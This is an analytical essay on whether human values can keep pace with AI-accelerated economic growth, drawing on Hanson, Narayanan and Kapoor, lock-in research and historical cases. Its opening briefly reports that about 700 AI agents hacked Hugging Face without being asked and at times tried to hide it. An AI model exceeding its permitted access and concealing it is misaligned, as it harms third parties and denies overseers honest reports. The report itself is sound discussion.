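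New guidelines don't guarantee new behaviour, just as a new accident law didn't change what Americans believed about responsibility. In July 2026, roughly 700 OpenAI agents hacked the AI platform Hugging Face and at times tried to hide it, although OpenAI had not asked them to. Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI division, afterwards called for urgency about safety.

The content of the codes matters even more than how quickly developers revise them. Microsoft wants its models to stay under human control rather than adopt whatever values would suit an AI economy. A model that faithfully follows people's judgement can adapt only as fast as that judgement changes, so it will share people's lag behind the economy however quickly developers retrain it.

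### Learning from text that is already old

The text that models learn from may also hold values back. In *AI isn't the future, it will trap us in the past*, the political scientist Öhman argues that AI gives the dead power over the living because it consists of recorded data. He accepts that AI can innovate but, drawing on the philosopher Hannah Arendt, distinguishes innovation from the capacity to begin something new. He thinks the past would stifle that capacity even if AI treated everyone fairly.

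His argument is philosophical, but fast growth would make it matter in practice. If a model were trained ten months into a burst of monthly doubling, on equal amounts of text from each of the past twenty years, about 96 per cent of that text would come from before the burst. Developers could give recent text more weight, but there would be little recent text unless AI systems had written it.

*The Lock-in Hypothesis* (Qiu, He and colleagues, 2025) studies a related danger, in which models learn people's beliefs, repeat them to people, and then learn them again with more confidence. In its mathematical model, *N* − 1 people and one AI system try to estimate an unknown quantity. Each person keeps taking imperfect measurements. The AI takes no measurements and pools people's beliefs, giving each a weight λ₁. People then treat its answer as independent evidence with weight λ₂, although it partly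 consists of their own earlier beliefs.

A belief that makes this round trip comes back multiplied by

(*N* − 1) × λ₁ × λ₂.

If the result is below 1, the echo fades and new measurements eventually lead everyone to the truth. If it is above 1, the echo grows exponentially while real evidence builds up steadily, so early errors outweigh everything learned later, and people would become permanently certain of something false. With 100 people, weights just over 0.1 are enough for this to happen.

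This mechanism is possible, but it could fail for obvious reasons. People trust each member of a large crowd less than they trust a friend, they check facts, and AI systems can learn from sources other than people. Qiu and colleagues say that nobody yet knows how these forces balance. They also ran simulations in which 100 artificial people repeatedly consulted an AI authority on four contested topics, and opinion ended up near one extreme every time. But the same small language model played both the people and the authority, so its biases may explain some of the agreement.

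The evidence from real people came from about 838,000 conversations that some 167,000 users had on the chat website. The study measured how varied users' messages were on morality, politics and religion, and looked for a sudden bend in the trend when the site switched to a new version of GPT. Variety turned downwards at all three switches that could be tested. Over the longer term, it fell among users of GPT-4 and rose among users of GPT-3.5. Among the most active users, all six measures of variety suggested a loss after updates, but only two of the results were statistically significant.

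Qiu and colleagues call this evidence preliminary and are not sure why the drops occurred. Their measure also covers the range of subjects and ideas in users' messages, and people might write about fewer things because a new model is better at some of them. It cannot show that anyone's values had stopped changing, let alone that old views had returned. The risk still matters because even a small slowdown would add years to the wait. If talking to AI halved the rate at which people's values adjusted, the wait after a ten-month burst would be about 150 years instead of 74.

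### Whose equilibrium?

Hanson expects billions of ems, perhaps trillions. Ten billion ems running at a thousand times human speed would have ten trillion years of experience in each calendar year, compared with about eight billion for humanity. Measured by experience, almost all life in that economy would therefore be lived close to equilibrium. But to a person watching from outside, em values would shift as far in a month as the values that suit the present economy shift in about 15 years.

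The ems' equilibrium would depend heavily on selective fit. Hanson says that most ems would love their jobs and think it good to be an em, while working at least half their waking hours for barely enough to keep running. Employers would have copied the people who didn't mind this life and passed over those who did, and most people alive today would have no copies among the ems. The ems' contentment would therefore be weak evidence of functional fit.

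Developers would determine how AI systems of the present kind reach an equilibrium with the economy. If developers succeed in keeping the systems under human control, the systems' values will change no faster than people's, which will still need decades to adapt. If developers instead let the systems' values follow the economy, those values could catch up within about a year of a burst of growth, and people would live alongside AI systems whose values had changed faster than their own.

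## Would people's existing values slow the growth down?

The calculations so far have taken the speed of growth as given, but people can slow it at many points. Voters can refuse permission for a data centre, regulators can keep driverless cars off the roads, and workers can decline to use a tool they dislike. If people block enough of what offends them, the economy might never grow fast enough for their values to lag far behind.

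### What it would cost to keep the gap small

If a society has an adjustment time of 30 years and never lets the gap exceed today's 2 doublings, then by the gap formula its output can double no faster than every 15 years, which is about the recent pace.

Alternating bursts and pauses wouldn't raise average growth above this limit. If growth stops when the gap is 2, the gap takes about 21 years to shrink to 1 as values adjust, and a single doubling then returns it to 2. Steady growth is faster because it keeps the gap at 2, and values adjust more quickly when the gap is wider.

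The amount of output lost to this restraint depends on how fast the economy could otherwise have grown. After ten years at the limit, output would be 1.6 times its starting level, while an economy that doubled every year would have grown about a thousandfold. Some of the lost output would be medicine and food, so some people would die because of the restraint.

Real resistance would probably build up gradually. Suppose it slows growth in proportion to the gap and stops growth altogether when the gap reaches 10, an invented figure. If technology alone would allow *r* doublings a year, the economy settles at

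*r* / (1 + *rτ*/10)

doublings a year. With *τ* at 30 years, technology that allows yearly doubling produces a doubling every four years, and technology that allows monthly doubling produces one every 3.1 years. Technology twelve times as fast speeds up growth by only about 30 per cent, because people's tolerance has become the main limit.

### The case that society sets the pace

The best-known argument for gradual change comes from the computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor (2025), in their Knight First Amendment Institute essay *AI as Normal Technology*. By "normal" they mean comparable to electricity or the internet, so they expect large effects, but over decades. They distinguish inventing new AI methods from developing products, people deciding to use those products, and organisations and laws changing in ways that make the products useful. A laboratory breakthrough directly speeds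 up only the invention of methods.

Narayanan and Kapoor compare AlphaZero, a chess program, with driverless cars. In a few hours, AlphaZero learned to play better than any human, because it could practice against itself and its mistakes harmed no one. Driverless cars went through a similar cycle of practice and improvement, but it took more than two decades because developers had to limit each round of testing on real roads for safety. Narayanan and Kapoor expect similar delays in other fields where AI must learn from experiments on people, such as drug testing and economic policy.

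*A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025) adds that AI can't remove these limits by improving its own design, because the limits lie outside it. Air traffic control still runs on technology from the middle of the twentieth century, although everyone can see the harm the delay does. About 12 per cent of American doctors asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis in 2024, up from 11 per cent the year before.

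The history of technology gives them a good deal of support. American factories took from about 1880 to 1930 to switch from steam and water power to electric motors (Devine, 1983, *From Shafts to Wires*). *How Do New Technologies Diffuse?* (Fink, Menéndez and Raffo) estimated how long 31 technologies took to reach each of 139 countries after their invention. The average was 41 years, close to the 45 that *An Exploration of Technology Diffusion* (Comin and Hobijn, 2010) found for a smaller set of technologies.

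| Technology | Year of invention | Average delay before a country adopted it |
|---|---|---|
| Mechanical spindles | 1779 | 117 years |
| Electricity | 1882 | 49 years |
| Solar power | 1954 | 56 years |
| Personal computers | 1973 | 14 years |
| Internet | 1983 | 6 years |
| 4G mobile networks | 2009 | 2 years |

The shorter delays for recent technologies are a problem for Narayanan and Kapoor, who doubt that adoption is speeding up. Part of the fall may only reflect when the data end. The 4G figures stop in 2023, so no country could show a delay of more than 14 years, and the slowest adopters aren't counted yet. Mobile networks could also build on existing masts and customers, whereas solar power, which needed new equipment and cheaper panels, took as long as many nineteenth-century inventions.

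Surveys of AI use show the same quick but shallow uptake. According to Harvard University's *GenAI Adoption Tracker*, 60.8 per cent of Americans aged 18 to 64 used generative AI in August 2026, and it had spread through workplaces in a third of the time personal computers took. But people used it for only 5.3 per cent of working hours. Nordqvist (2026), in *Nearly half of employed US adults say they use Generative AI*, reported 6.3 per cent for May, though one summer's dip may mean nothing. Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues (2026), in *Firm Data on AI*, surveyed nearly 6,000 executives in four countries. About 69 per cent of their firms used AI, yet nine in ten executives said it had not affected employment or productivity over the previous three years. They expected it to raise productivity by 1.4 per cent over the next three.

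Little of this slowness comes from values. Owners of steam-powered factories had no moral objection to electric motors. As Narayanan and Kapoor explain, the motors saved little until owners rebuilt whole factories around production lines and trained workers differently. So the essay makes a good case that society limits growth, but a weaker one that people's values do.

Several replies describe ways AI could escape the usual delays. *Lab vs. Life*, a sympathetic analysis of the essay, suggests that AI may adapt itself to existing jobs, sparing firms much of the reorganisation that electricity required. It also suggests that start-ups, lightly regulated countries or companies that ignore the rules, as Uber ignored taxi laws, could outcompete cautious rivals. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that they are more likely to be wrong if AI learns to improve itself. *AI is not normal technology* grants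 that adoption is slow where safety matters, but argues that AI may still change what it means to be human more than any earlier technology. If so, each doubling of output might require a larger change in values than past doublings did, and even slow growth could leave values far behind.

In their latest statement, *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) still expect human and organisational change to set the pace, but they don't want to preserve every obstacle. They criticise bans on legal advice from AI and resistance to driverless cars, which they consider safer than human drivers.

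### A reactor that never opened and looms that kept coming

In 1978 Austria asked voters whether to switch on a finished nuclear power station at Zwentendorf. They said no by 50.5 to 49.5 per cent. Parliament banned nuclear power that December, and the reactor never started. Austrians have kept to this decision for almost half a century.

The Luddites had far less success. They were English textile workers who broke machines, mainly between 1811 and 1816, because employers were using them to cut wages and avoid hiring trained craftsmen. Parliament had repealed old laws protecting the woollen trades in 1809. In 1812 it made machine-breaking punishable by death, and the government sent some 12,000 soldiers to the affected districts. Britain had roughly 2,400 power looms in 1813 and about 100,000 twenty years later.

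Political power explains part of the difference. Austrians could decide the matter by vote, whereas most Luddites had no vote and the law forbade them to form unions. A nuclear plant is also easier to stop than a loom, because it is a single large site that can't open without permission. *AI is already here* (Research Communities by Springer Nature, 2026) cites a study of 130 technologies in 228 countries in which smaller and simpler ones generally spread faster.

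Austria also lost little by rejecting nuclear power. It had plenty of hydroelectric power and could buy more electricity abroad, and it is still richer per person than France, which gets most of its electricity from reactors. By contrast, a town that kept using hand looms would have lost its customers to cheaper cloth from the next town.

AI partly resembles both cases. Opponents can stop a data centre much as the Austrians stopped Zwentendorf, but would find it much harder to stop people from using software that runs in a data centre elsewhere.

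### Can one permissive place decide for everyone?

Hanson argues that resistance fails when the forbidden practice is productive enough. His example is scanning human brains to make ems, which would probably destroy the brain, at least at first. An em economy would need only a small number of people, including some children, to be scanned. If most countries banned scanning and a few allowed it, those few would quickly outgrow the rest. Other countries would foresee this and allow scanning too, unless all countries agreed to ban it.

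The argument depends on the size of the advantage. Suppose a place that allows the practice starts with 1 per cent of world output, while output in the rest of the world keeps doubling every 15 years.

| Growth in the permissive place | Time until it produces half of world output |
|---|---|
| Half a percentage point a year faster than elsewhere | about 920 years |
| Doubles every 6.3 years | 72 years |
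| Doubles every year | 7 years |
| Doubles every month | under 7 months |

So Austria's refusal is weak evidence about whether a country could hold out against an economy that doubled every year. But a place with 1 per cent of world output could hardly grow that fast alone. It would need advanced chips, and a few companies in Taiwan, South Korea, the Netherlands and the United States supply most of these chips and the machines that make them. If those four countries cooperated, governments could enforce a ban without worldwide agreement until the permissive place could make its own chips.

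Hanson supports his argument by claiming that new eras have "consistently won such conflicts", but there have been only two such transitions. Japan fits his claim well. Its rulers shut out most foreign trade from the 1630s until American warships, some of them steam-powered, arrived in 1853. Within a generation the country was industrialising.

Child labour fits Hanson's claim less well. Early British cotton mills relied heavily on children, yet Britain remained the leading industrial country for decades after Parliament restricted their hours. Hanson could reply that he meant only conflicts over an era's key activities, and that mills turned out not to need children. But if a practice counts as key only when its opponents lose, no case could refute the claim. It is more useful as a warning about practices an economy can't replace, though nobody can be sure in advance which those are.

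He also doesn't say how long the losing side can hold out. The foragers of the eastern Baltic held out for about two thousand years. Even a thirty-year delay would matter a great deal, because it is as long as the adjustment time.

### What voters, companies and governments did in 2026

In the November 2026 US elections, voters sided against data centres in 40 of 41 local ballot measures (Williams 2026, *Voters Reject Data Centers In 40 Of 41 Ballot Measures*). *Data Centers Were on the Ballot Across the US, and They Lost* (Ruddock 2026) describes bans and restrictions in Ohio that passed with more than 70 per cent of the vote. The incoming governors of Georgia and Maine had called for a pause in construction, and the incoming governor of Texas had urged a halt until the legislature could pass restrictions. Leading the Future, a campaign group with donors from the AI industry, and its affiliates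 spent millions of dollars to little effect.

These votes are good evidence that people can organise quickly against AI's physical infrastructure, but weaker evidence of a clash of values. *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects* (Mahoney, 2026) attributes the results to anger over utility bills and pollution, and *Data centers were on the ballot, and voters sent unmistakable message* (Betz, 2026) mentions electricity costs, local control and the speed of construction. Someone who votes against a data centre because of her electricity bill might welcome one with its own power supply. Only the objections about local control and the speed of construction look much like a defence of existing values.

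Opposition had also already formed in most of the places that voted. A company that loses in one town can try the next, which is Hanson's argument on a small scale. Statewide pauses would be harder to avoid, and national ones harder still.

AI companies have delayed some of their own products. Reuters reported in September 2026 that OpenAI had shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra after the model fell short in safety tests. The company released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November, so the public waited only weeks for a new model. Holding back a model also does little to slow the technology if the company keeps using it for its own research.

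On 29 September leading AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments. Reuters reported in December that six companies had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year. Auditors may find reasons to delay a model, but the accord does not limit how fast the companies may build.

### Values, power lines and chips

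We can tell which delays come from values by asking what would happen if nobody objected to AI, and then what would happen if electricity and chips were plentiful.

| Delay | If nobody objected to AI | If power and chips were plentiful |
|---|---|---|
| Local bans on data centres | Would disappear | Would shrink, because high bills drive much of the opposition |
| Waits for a grid connection | Would mostly remain | Would disappear |
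| Shortages of memory chips | Would remain | Would disappear |
| Releases held back after safety tests | Would shrink, though customers would still want reliable models | Would remain |
| Firms learning to use AI well | Would mostly remain | Would remain |

The delays also overlap. If a data centre must wait five years for a grid connection, a two-year ban on construction may not delay it at all. Resistance would matter more once engineers had solved the shortages, because it would then be the main obstacle. But by then the gains from going ahead would also be larger, so people would be more tempted to drop their objections.

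Even a long delay would do little to help values keep up if growth then came all at once. Suppose people stopped growth completely for 20 years and then allowed ten monthly doublings. During the pause, their values would keep adjusting to the existing economy, cutting the starting gap from 2 to about 1. But values couldn't adjust to changes that hadn't happened yet, so the burst would still leave a gap of 10.9, compared with 11.8 without the pause. To keep the gap below 5, people would have to spread the same ten doublings over more than fifty years without giving in to the temptation to speed up.

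## Could a mismatch between values and the economy last, and what could end it?

Spreading growth over half a century would keep the gap small, but people may not manage to spread it out. If they don't, the gap model predicts some decades of poor fit between values and the economy, followed by recovery, because growth eventually stops and values keep adjusting. Several writers doubt the recovery. Some think people can't absorb that much change, and others think modern societies have lost whatever used to bring values back into line.

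### Is there a limit to how much change people can take?

In *Future Shock* (1970), the American writer Alvin Toffler argued that everyone has an "adaptive range" of change and novelty within which they cope well. Above that range, he argued, they suffer "future shock" and become confused, then irritable and finally apathetic.

Much of Toffler's evidence came from extreme situations. British researchers who studied 5,000 Allied combat casualties described soldiers becoming tired, then jumpy, then completely withdrawn. After a tornado wrecked Waco, Texas, in 1953, a girl climbed into a music shop through its broken window and calmly bought a record. Toffler saw similar confusion in travellers abroad. He also cited laboratory tests with lights, sounds and symbols, which showed that every task has a speed above which people can't perform it.

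These cases are weak evidence about values. The soldiers were exhausted and in danger of death, so novelty was only one of their problems. A limit on how fast people can respond to a flashing light doesn't show whether they could rethink their views on marriage over ten years.

Research on life events comes closer. In the 1960s the psychiatrists Thomas Holmes and Richard Rahe gave points to common upheavals, such as 100 for the death of a spouse, 50 for marriage and 36 for a new line of work. Toffler used their early results. Rahe and Arthur reviewed later results in *Life Change and Illness Studies* (1976) and found that illness tended to follow periods of change. Heart patients, for example, had nearly twice their usual amount of change in the six months before a heart attack. But most of these findings were group averages, and in some early studies about 30 per cent of people with very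 high scores stayed well over the following year.

The link was also weak. When Rahe and two colleagues followed about 2,700 American sailors in 1970, the correlation between earlier life changes and later illness was about 0.12, so the changes explained less than 2 per cent of the differences in illness. A later comparison, summarised in Simply Psychology's *Social Readjustment Rating Scale (SRRS)*, found that everyday irritations such as rising prices and lost belongings predicted anxiety and depression better than major events did. People also cope with disaster better than Toffler's examples suggest. *Trajectories of Resilience and Dysfunction Following Potential Trauma* (Galatzer-Levy, Huang and Bonanno, 2018) reviewed 54 studies of events such as bereavement and injury, and found that about two-thirds of people stayed psychologically healthy throughout.

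*Future Shock Revisited* (2015), a reassessment in the futurists' journal APF Compass, argues that people have proved more adaptable than Toffler forecast. That may be right, but the past half-century was an easier test than he expected, because world output has grown more slowly since 1970 than in the 1960s.

If each doubling of output forced a worker into a new line of work, the worker would accumulate 36 points on Holmes and Rahe's stress scale every fifteen years at the recent pace of growth, but 432 points a year with monthly doubling. Holmes and Rahe treated anything above 300 as a high risk of illness. If machines did nearly all the work, though, most people would retire once, for 45 points, and not change jobs again. Toffler's limit therefore matters most for people who have to keep up with the economy. It is a reason to expect distress during a burst of growth, but not to expect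 values to stop adjusting afterwards.

### Growing in order to stay in place

The German sociologist Hartmut Rosa thinks a mismatch between values and the economy is normal in modern life. In *Se il nostro problema è l’accelerazione, la «risonanza» può essere la soluzione?*, he defines a modern society as one that has to grow, speed up and innovate just to stay as it is. He calls this dynamic stabilisation, and thinks it has been true of Western countries since the eighteenth century.

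If each worker produces 2 per cent more every year and total output stays flat, firms need about 18 per cent fewer workers after ten years. The society must then increase output, cut working hours or live with unemployment. Pensions and public debts also depend on future growth. So people keep the economy growing to protect what they have, and that growth keeps changing how they live.

Rosa also argues that society now changes faster than one generation replaces another. A son could once expect to do his father's work. Later, each generation chose its own occupation and kept it, and now many people change occupation several times. Meanwhile, democratic debate takes about as long as it ever did, so politics falls behind markets.

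This resembles the gap model's steady gap of about two doublings. Such a gap can exist even when people act sensibly. Nunn (2022), one of the economists behind the study of climate and tradition, argues that relying on tradition can be the best strategy overall even when it leaves people with customs that no longer suit their surroundings.

Japan is a useful test of Rosa's claim, because its economy has grown by less than 1 per cent a year on average since the early 1990s. Unemployment stayed low, life expectancy kept rising, and the political system survived. Rosa could answer that Japan kept innovating, and that its government borrowed more than twice the country's annual output. But Japan suggests that a modern society can stay stable with far less growth than it is used to.

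Rosa's theory gives no reason to expect a stable mismatch under monthly doubling, because growth would hit physical limits long before the gap could stabilize. He thinks that constant escalation eventually undermines the society that depends on it.

### Hanson's dreamtime

Hanson has a different reason for expecting mismatch. In his 2009 essay *This is the Dream Time*, he compared the present with the distant past and the distant future. Foragers lived in small, scattered groups, close to subsistence, and their world hardly changed. Their beliefs were often false, but rarely in ways that harmed them much. He expects our distant descendants to live similarly, spread across space, with little left to discover and populations that have grown until most people are poor again. He calls the present the dreamtime, a brief exception when people can hold harmful delusions and still prosper.

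Hanson gave several reasons. Wealth lets people survive mistakes that would once have killed them. Knowledge grows so fast that almost any idea seems possible. People evolved to show off their loyalty and good character without realising it, and habits that did this with little effort in a small band, such as caring visibly for the sick, now cost vast sums. Specialists produce music, stories and advertisements far more seductive than anything foragers encountered. Hanson's main evidence was that people in rich countries have far fewer children than they could afford.

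In this version the mismatch is temporary and mostly harmless to those living through it. Hanson later decided he had stopped thinking too soon. *Dreamtime Drift* (2024) lists what he had missed: culture was also changing faster from within, the mismatch might get worse during the dreamtime, and bringing back the old pressures could be very painful.

### Cultural drift and its four conditions

In *Our Big Oops* (2025), Hanson compares culture to a car, which stays on the road only if the driver sees well enough and the wheels respond quickly enough for the road's bends. Cultures stay adapted only if there is enough variety among them and enough selection between them to keep up with changes in their surroundings and to offset their own drift. He thinks variety and selection have declined, while surroundings change faster and cultures drift more.

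| Condition | Three hundred years ago | Now |
|---|---|---|
| Variety | Hundreds of thousands of largely separate peasant cultures | One elite culture that spans the world |
| Selection | War, famine and disease often wiped out cultures | Mainly differences in birth rates |
| Change in surroundings | Population doubled about every thousand years | The economy doubles in under 20 years |
| Internal drift | Peasants were reluctant to change | People admire activists who change norms |

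He applies this only to norms that are hard for one person or firm to change alone. A firm can try a new payroll system without anyone's permission, and bad systems disappear with the firms that use them, so business methods still improve quickly. But nobody can change the normal age of marriage alone, so norms like that improve only when whole cultures with different norms compete.

Hanson gives no formula, but a simple one shows what his argument requires. Suppose random drift moves a culture's norms by a typical amount *s* in each generation, and selection removes a share *k* of their distance from the norms that would fit best. In the long run the typical distance is

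*s* / √(1 − (1 − *k*)²).

If *s* is 1 and selection removes 20 per cent of the distance each generation, norms stay about 1.7 units away from the best ones. If selection weakens to 2 per cent, the distance eventually reaches 5, but it is only 2.5 after four generations. If drift also doubles in strength, the distance reaches 4.2 after four generations. Weak selection alone would have increased the distance only a little so far. To explain a serious mismatch today, Hanson also needs faster drift, or drift in a consistent direction.

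Hanson thinks values are moving back towards those of foragers, because growing rich weakens the pressures that kept forager inclinations in check in farming societies. People return to more leisure, travel and equality, and to less religion and fewer children. For *Staying Like Foragers* (2026), he had three AI language models list 100 cultural changes in the West for each of four periods and classify each change as a move towards forager or farmer ways. Of the changes since 1926 that they could classify, 89 per cent were towards forager ways. The share was between 59 and 65 per cent in the two centuries before, and 37 per cent between 1400 and 1726. This is weak support for his theory, because the same models chose and scored the changes, and the internet text they were trained on may well have included the theory.

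Hanson expects that if present trends continue, world population and output will peak and then fall, and innovation will stop. Small religious groups with large families would then come to dominate the world within a few centuries.

### How strong is the case for drift?

Most of the evidence for a mismatch comes from fertility. Hanson also mentions mental illness, drug addiction, tangled laws and excessive spending on education and medicine, but each could have other causes, and he doesn't measure how far any of them has moved from what would suit us.

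Even the evidence from fertility is less clear than it looks. American women had about 2.2 children on average in the mid-1930s, 3.7 in 1957 and fewer than 1.8 by the mid-1970s, so family size can rise as well as fall within a generation. Israel is rich, urban and closely tied to the rest of the developed world, yet its women have nearly three children on average, and even secular Jewish women have about two. The World Values Survey also provides evidence against a single world culture, since it shows countries moving apart on most questions. Hanson could reply that he means the elites who set policy, and that a survey of the general public includes few of them.

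The step from fewer people to no innovation is also doubtful. Hanson relies on economic models in which new ideas come from researchers, so a shrinking population produces fewer ideas. *Considerations on Cultural Drift*, an essay based partly on an interview with him, calls this the weakest part of his argument. It quotes Boyd and Richerson, who think that universities and laboratories have made innovation less dependent on population size. Boyd would worry about a population of 100,000, but he regards 10 billion as plenty. Hanson replies that Boyd probably doesn't know the relevant economics, but he accepts that human-level AI could keep innovation going without people. His forecast of decline therefore applies to a world where such AI doesn't arrive in time, and the economy wouldn't double every month in that world.

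A more basic objection is that low selective fit need not be bad. *Trying to understand Hanson's Cultural Drift argument* asks from whose point of view drift is a problem. If the Amish replace today's liberal cultures, selection between cultures is working. The losses Hanson fears, such as less liberty and centuries of stagnation, are losses by the standards of the culture he calls maladapted.

Hanson answers that anyone who wants to achieve something through descendants needs to have descendants. This is a good reply to people whose hopes depend on a lineage or tradition lasting, but it has much less force for someone who mainly wants people to live well.

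### Did values adapt to industry or not?

Hanson seems to hold two incompatible views. He says in *How Culturally Plastic?* that a few centuries were enough to create values suited to industry, but he also thinks industrial culture has long been drifting away from what is adaptive.

The two views are compatible if the first is about whether values suit the economy and the second is about whether selection favors them. Long schooling, fixed hours and small families suit an industrial economy, but people who live this way have too few children to replace themselves.

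The historian Ian Morris argued in a book that each era's values were adapted to the way people obtained energy. In his 2015 review, *Ian Morris on Foragers, Farmers, Industry, & Ems*, Hanson agreed about foragers and farmers, because groups with badly suited values had died out over hundreds or thousands of generations. He saw no such process behind modern support for democracy and gender equality, because fewer than a dozen generations have lived with industry and surveys suggest that the same people changed their values as they became richer. Methods of work are an exception, since firms fail often enough for selection to improve them. So values can come to suit people's work and wishes within a lifetime or two without any test of whether they will last.

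This removes most of the contradiction, but not all of it. If Hanson is right that drift causes addiction and mental illness, they would be failures of functional fit too.

### When culture no longer needs people

Hanson sees AI as a possible cure for cultural drift. *AI Solution to Cultural Drift?* suggests that most people would resist letting markets run more of human life but might let them run the world of AI. Competition would then weed out badly adapted AI cultures. He says this could fail if people love AIs enough to protect them from the market, or fear them enough to tie them to human culture.

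Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, fear an outcome close to the one Hanson hopes for. They argue that culture has served people reasonably well partly because it depended on them. People had to make the songs, teach the customs and decide what to pass on, so a custom that ruined its followers tended to disappear with them. The Shakers, an American sect that forbade its members to have children, had several thousand members in the mid-nineteenth century and have only a handful today.

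Kulveit and colleagues expect AI to weaken this dependence in stages. AI first produces more of what people read, watch and hear, because it is cheaper than human writers and artists. It then becomes a companion and adviser to many people, and influences which ideas they encounter. In time, AI systems may pass ideas mostly to one another. At each stage, the spread of an idea depends less on whether it benefits people. This can happen without anyone planning it or any AI system turning against its makers. A culture friendly to AI could also make voters more willing to hand over jobs and government decisions, leaving people with less power to object later.

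For now, people have some control because they choose what to watch and pay for. A companion app that nobody likes will close. But an app can hold people's attention without improving their lives, as Hanson's remarks about seductive entertainment suggest. Kulveit and colleagues describe a plausible mechanism but offer little measurement of how far it has gone. The eight-week experiment with a covertly persuasive chatbot suggests that such influence is still weak, but we can't infer from it what growing up with an AI companion would do.

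AI-made culture might quickly move people's values towards whatever the new economy rewards. The gap between values and the economy would then seem to close, but people could end up approving of arrangements that serve them badly.

### If growth reaches physical limits

A mismatch would most surely end if the economy stopped changing. Hanson calculates that even if income doubled only once a century, within a million years it would grow by a factor far larger than the number of atoms in our galaxy. Energy would run short much sooner. People now use about 20 terawatts, and in the table, energy use is assumed to double whenever output does. The last column applies the gap model with an adjustment time of 30 years.

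| Limit | Doublings from now | Time if output doubles every 15 years | Time if it doubles every month | Years after monthly growth stops until the gap is 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All the sunlight that reaches Earth | 13 | about 200 years | 13 months | 81 |
| All the energy the Sun gives off | 44 | 660 years | under 4 years | 113 |

More efficient machines would lengthen these times, and waste heat on Earth would shorten them. Either way, very fast growth would end within a few years, and values could then come to fit the economy in about a century.

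That equilibrium might not be the last. Hanson thinks that unless governments limit births, populations will grow until most people live near subsistence. The Amish and the Haredim, who are strictly observant Jews, both have large families and together number about 2.5 million. If they kept doubling every twenty years while output leveled off at a thousand times its present level, output per person would fall back to today's level in about 430 years. Values would then have selective fit but might have lost functional fit, since a poor and crowded world would be a worse place to live.

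### If other groups take over

The mismatch could also end while growth continues, if groups whose values better fit the economy replaced everyone else. At their present population growth rates, the Amish and Haredim would match today's world population in about 230 years.

This depends on their children staying in the group. If each couple has six children and all of them stay, the group triples in a generation. If half leave, it grows by only 50 per cent in a generation, doubles in about 43 years, and takes about 500 years to match today's world population. If two-thirds leave, it doesn't grow at all. More of them might leave if the society around them were much richer.

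Replacement would produce selective fit, but Hanson doubts that the fit would last. He expects the victors to become rich, healthy and peaceful, merge into another world culture, and start drifting again. On this view, the result is a cycle lasting several centuries rather than a final equilibrium.

Selection could work far faster among AI systems or ems. In *Cultural Drift Of Digital Minds* (2024), Hanson considers an economy that doubles every few months. As in his em scenario, wages would fall to subsistence, and failing cultures would then once again die out. He is less sure about cultural variety, because cheap communication would make those cultures more alike. He also sees no reason for drift to slow. Selection would fit values to the economy within years, but only the values of digital minds.

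### If values freeze before they fit

If values were locked in, they would stop changing, but they might still not fit the economy. MacAskill's *What We Owe the Future* (2022) gives ancient China as an example of lock-in. Many schools of thought competed there until emperors of the Han dynasty adopted Confucianism as the official doctrine. It remained dominant, with interruptions, until the early twentieth century.

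Confucian rule still changed and eventually ended. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman argue in *AGI and Lock-in* (2022) that advanced AI could remove the usual causes. Founders die, their successors reinterpret their words, and rebels or invaders overthrow their institutions. An AI-run institution could keep a detailed record of its founders' values, perhaps including emulations of the founders to settle disputes. It could compare each new AI system with the record, store copies of the record in many places, and use the copies to correct errors. If each copy of a digit has a one in a thousand chance of corruption between checks, a majority vote among three copies fails about three times in a million, and more copies reduce the risk further. Finnveden and colleagues conclude that such an institution could pursue almost any values for millions of years, and possibly trillions.

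Keeping the record would be the institution's easiest task. It would also need AI systems that reliably act on the record and enough power to defeat every rival, and nobody has shown that either is achievable. But fast growth might make the attempt more likely. MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025), in Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, expect AI to compress many decades of technological change into a few years, so people would have to make lasting decisions quickly. MacAskill argues in *Persistent Path-Dependence*, another Forethought essay from 2025, that choices made this century about AI, political power and the settlement of space could have permanent effects.

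The timing of a lock-in would then matter a great deal. Freezing values right after ten monthly doublings would hold the gap at about 11.8 for as long as the lock-in lasted. Waiting 30 years would cut it to 4.3, and waiting 60 years to 1.6. Once the technology existed, freezing values could take a few years or less. The values would be settled, but they would fit the economy only by luck unless the founders also locked in a way of revising them. MacAskill prefers to postpone any such commitment and leave room for many moral views to compete.

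### If people slow the change or steer their values

Slowing growth on purpose would keep functional fit about as good as it is now, if enough people resisted the rewards of going faster. Values would settle only if growth stopped, and even then the gap would take about 21 years to halve. Slower growth wouldn't improve selective fit, since it doesn't raise birth rates or bring back competition between cultures.

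Hanson would rather change how values develop. In *The End of Culture*, he blames drift mainly on capitalism, which runs some parts of life and has changed them too fast for the others to keep up. This is close to Ogburn's original idea of lag. Hanson proposes replacing accidental cultural change with deliberate steering. People would have to learn to manage cultures, perhaps starting with companies; build governments that can achieve the goals they set; and come to care whether their own group will last. One mechanism he suggests is a market that forecasts a group's long-term success. Leaders would be rewarded when the forecast rises and dismissed when it falls.

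He admits that none of this is easy and doesn't say when it might happen. Success would produce selective fit by design, but functional fit only if people chose goals that were good for them. Past attempts to steer family life are discouraging. South Korea has spent more than $200 billion since 2006 on encouraging births, yet its fertility rate fell from about 1.1 children per woman to 0.72 in 2023, before recovering slightly.
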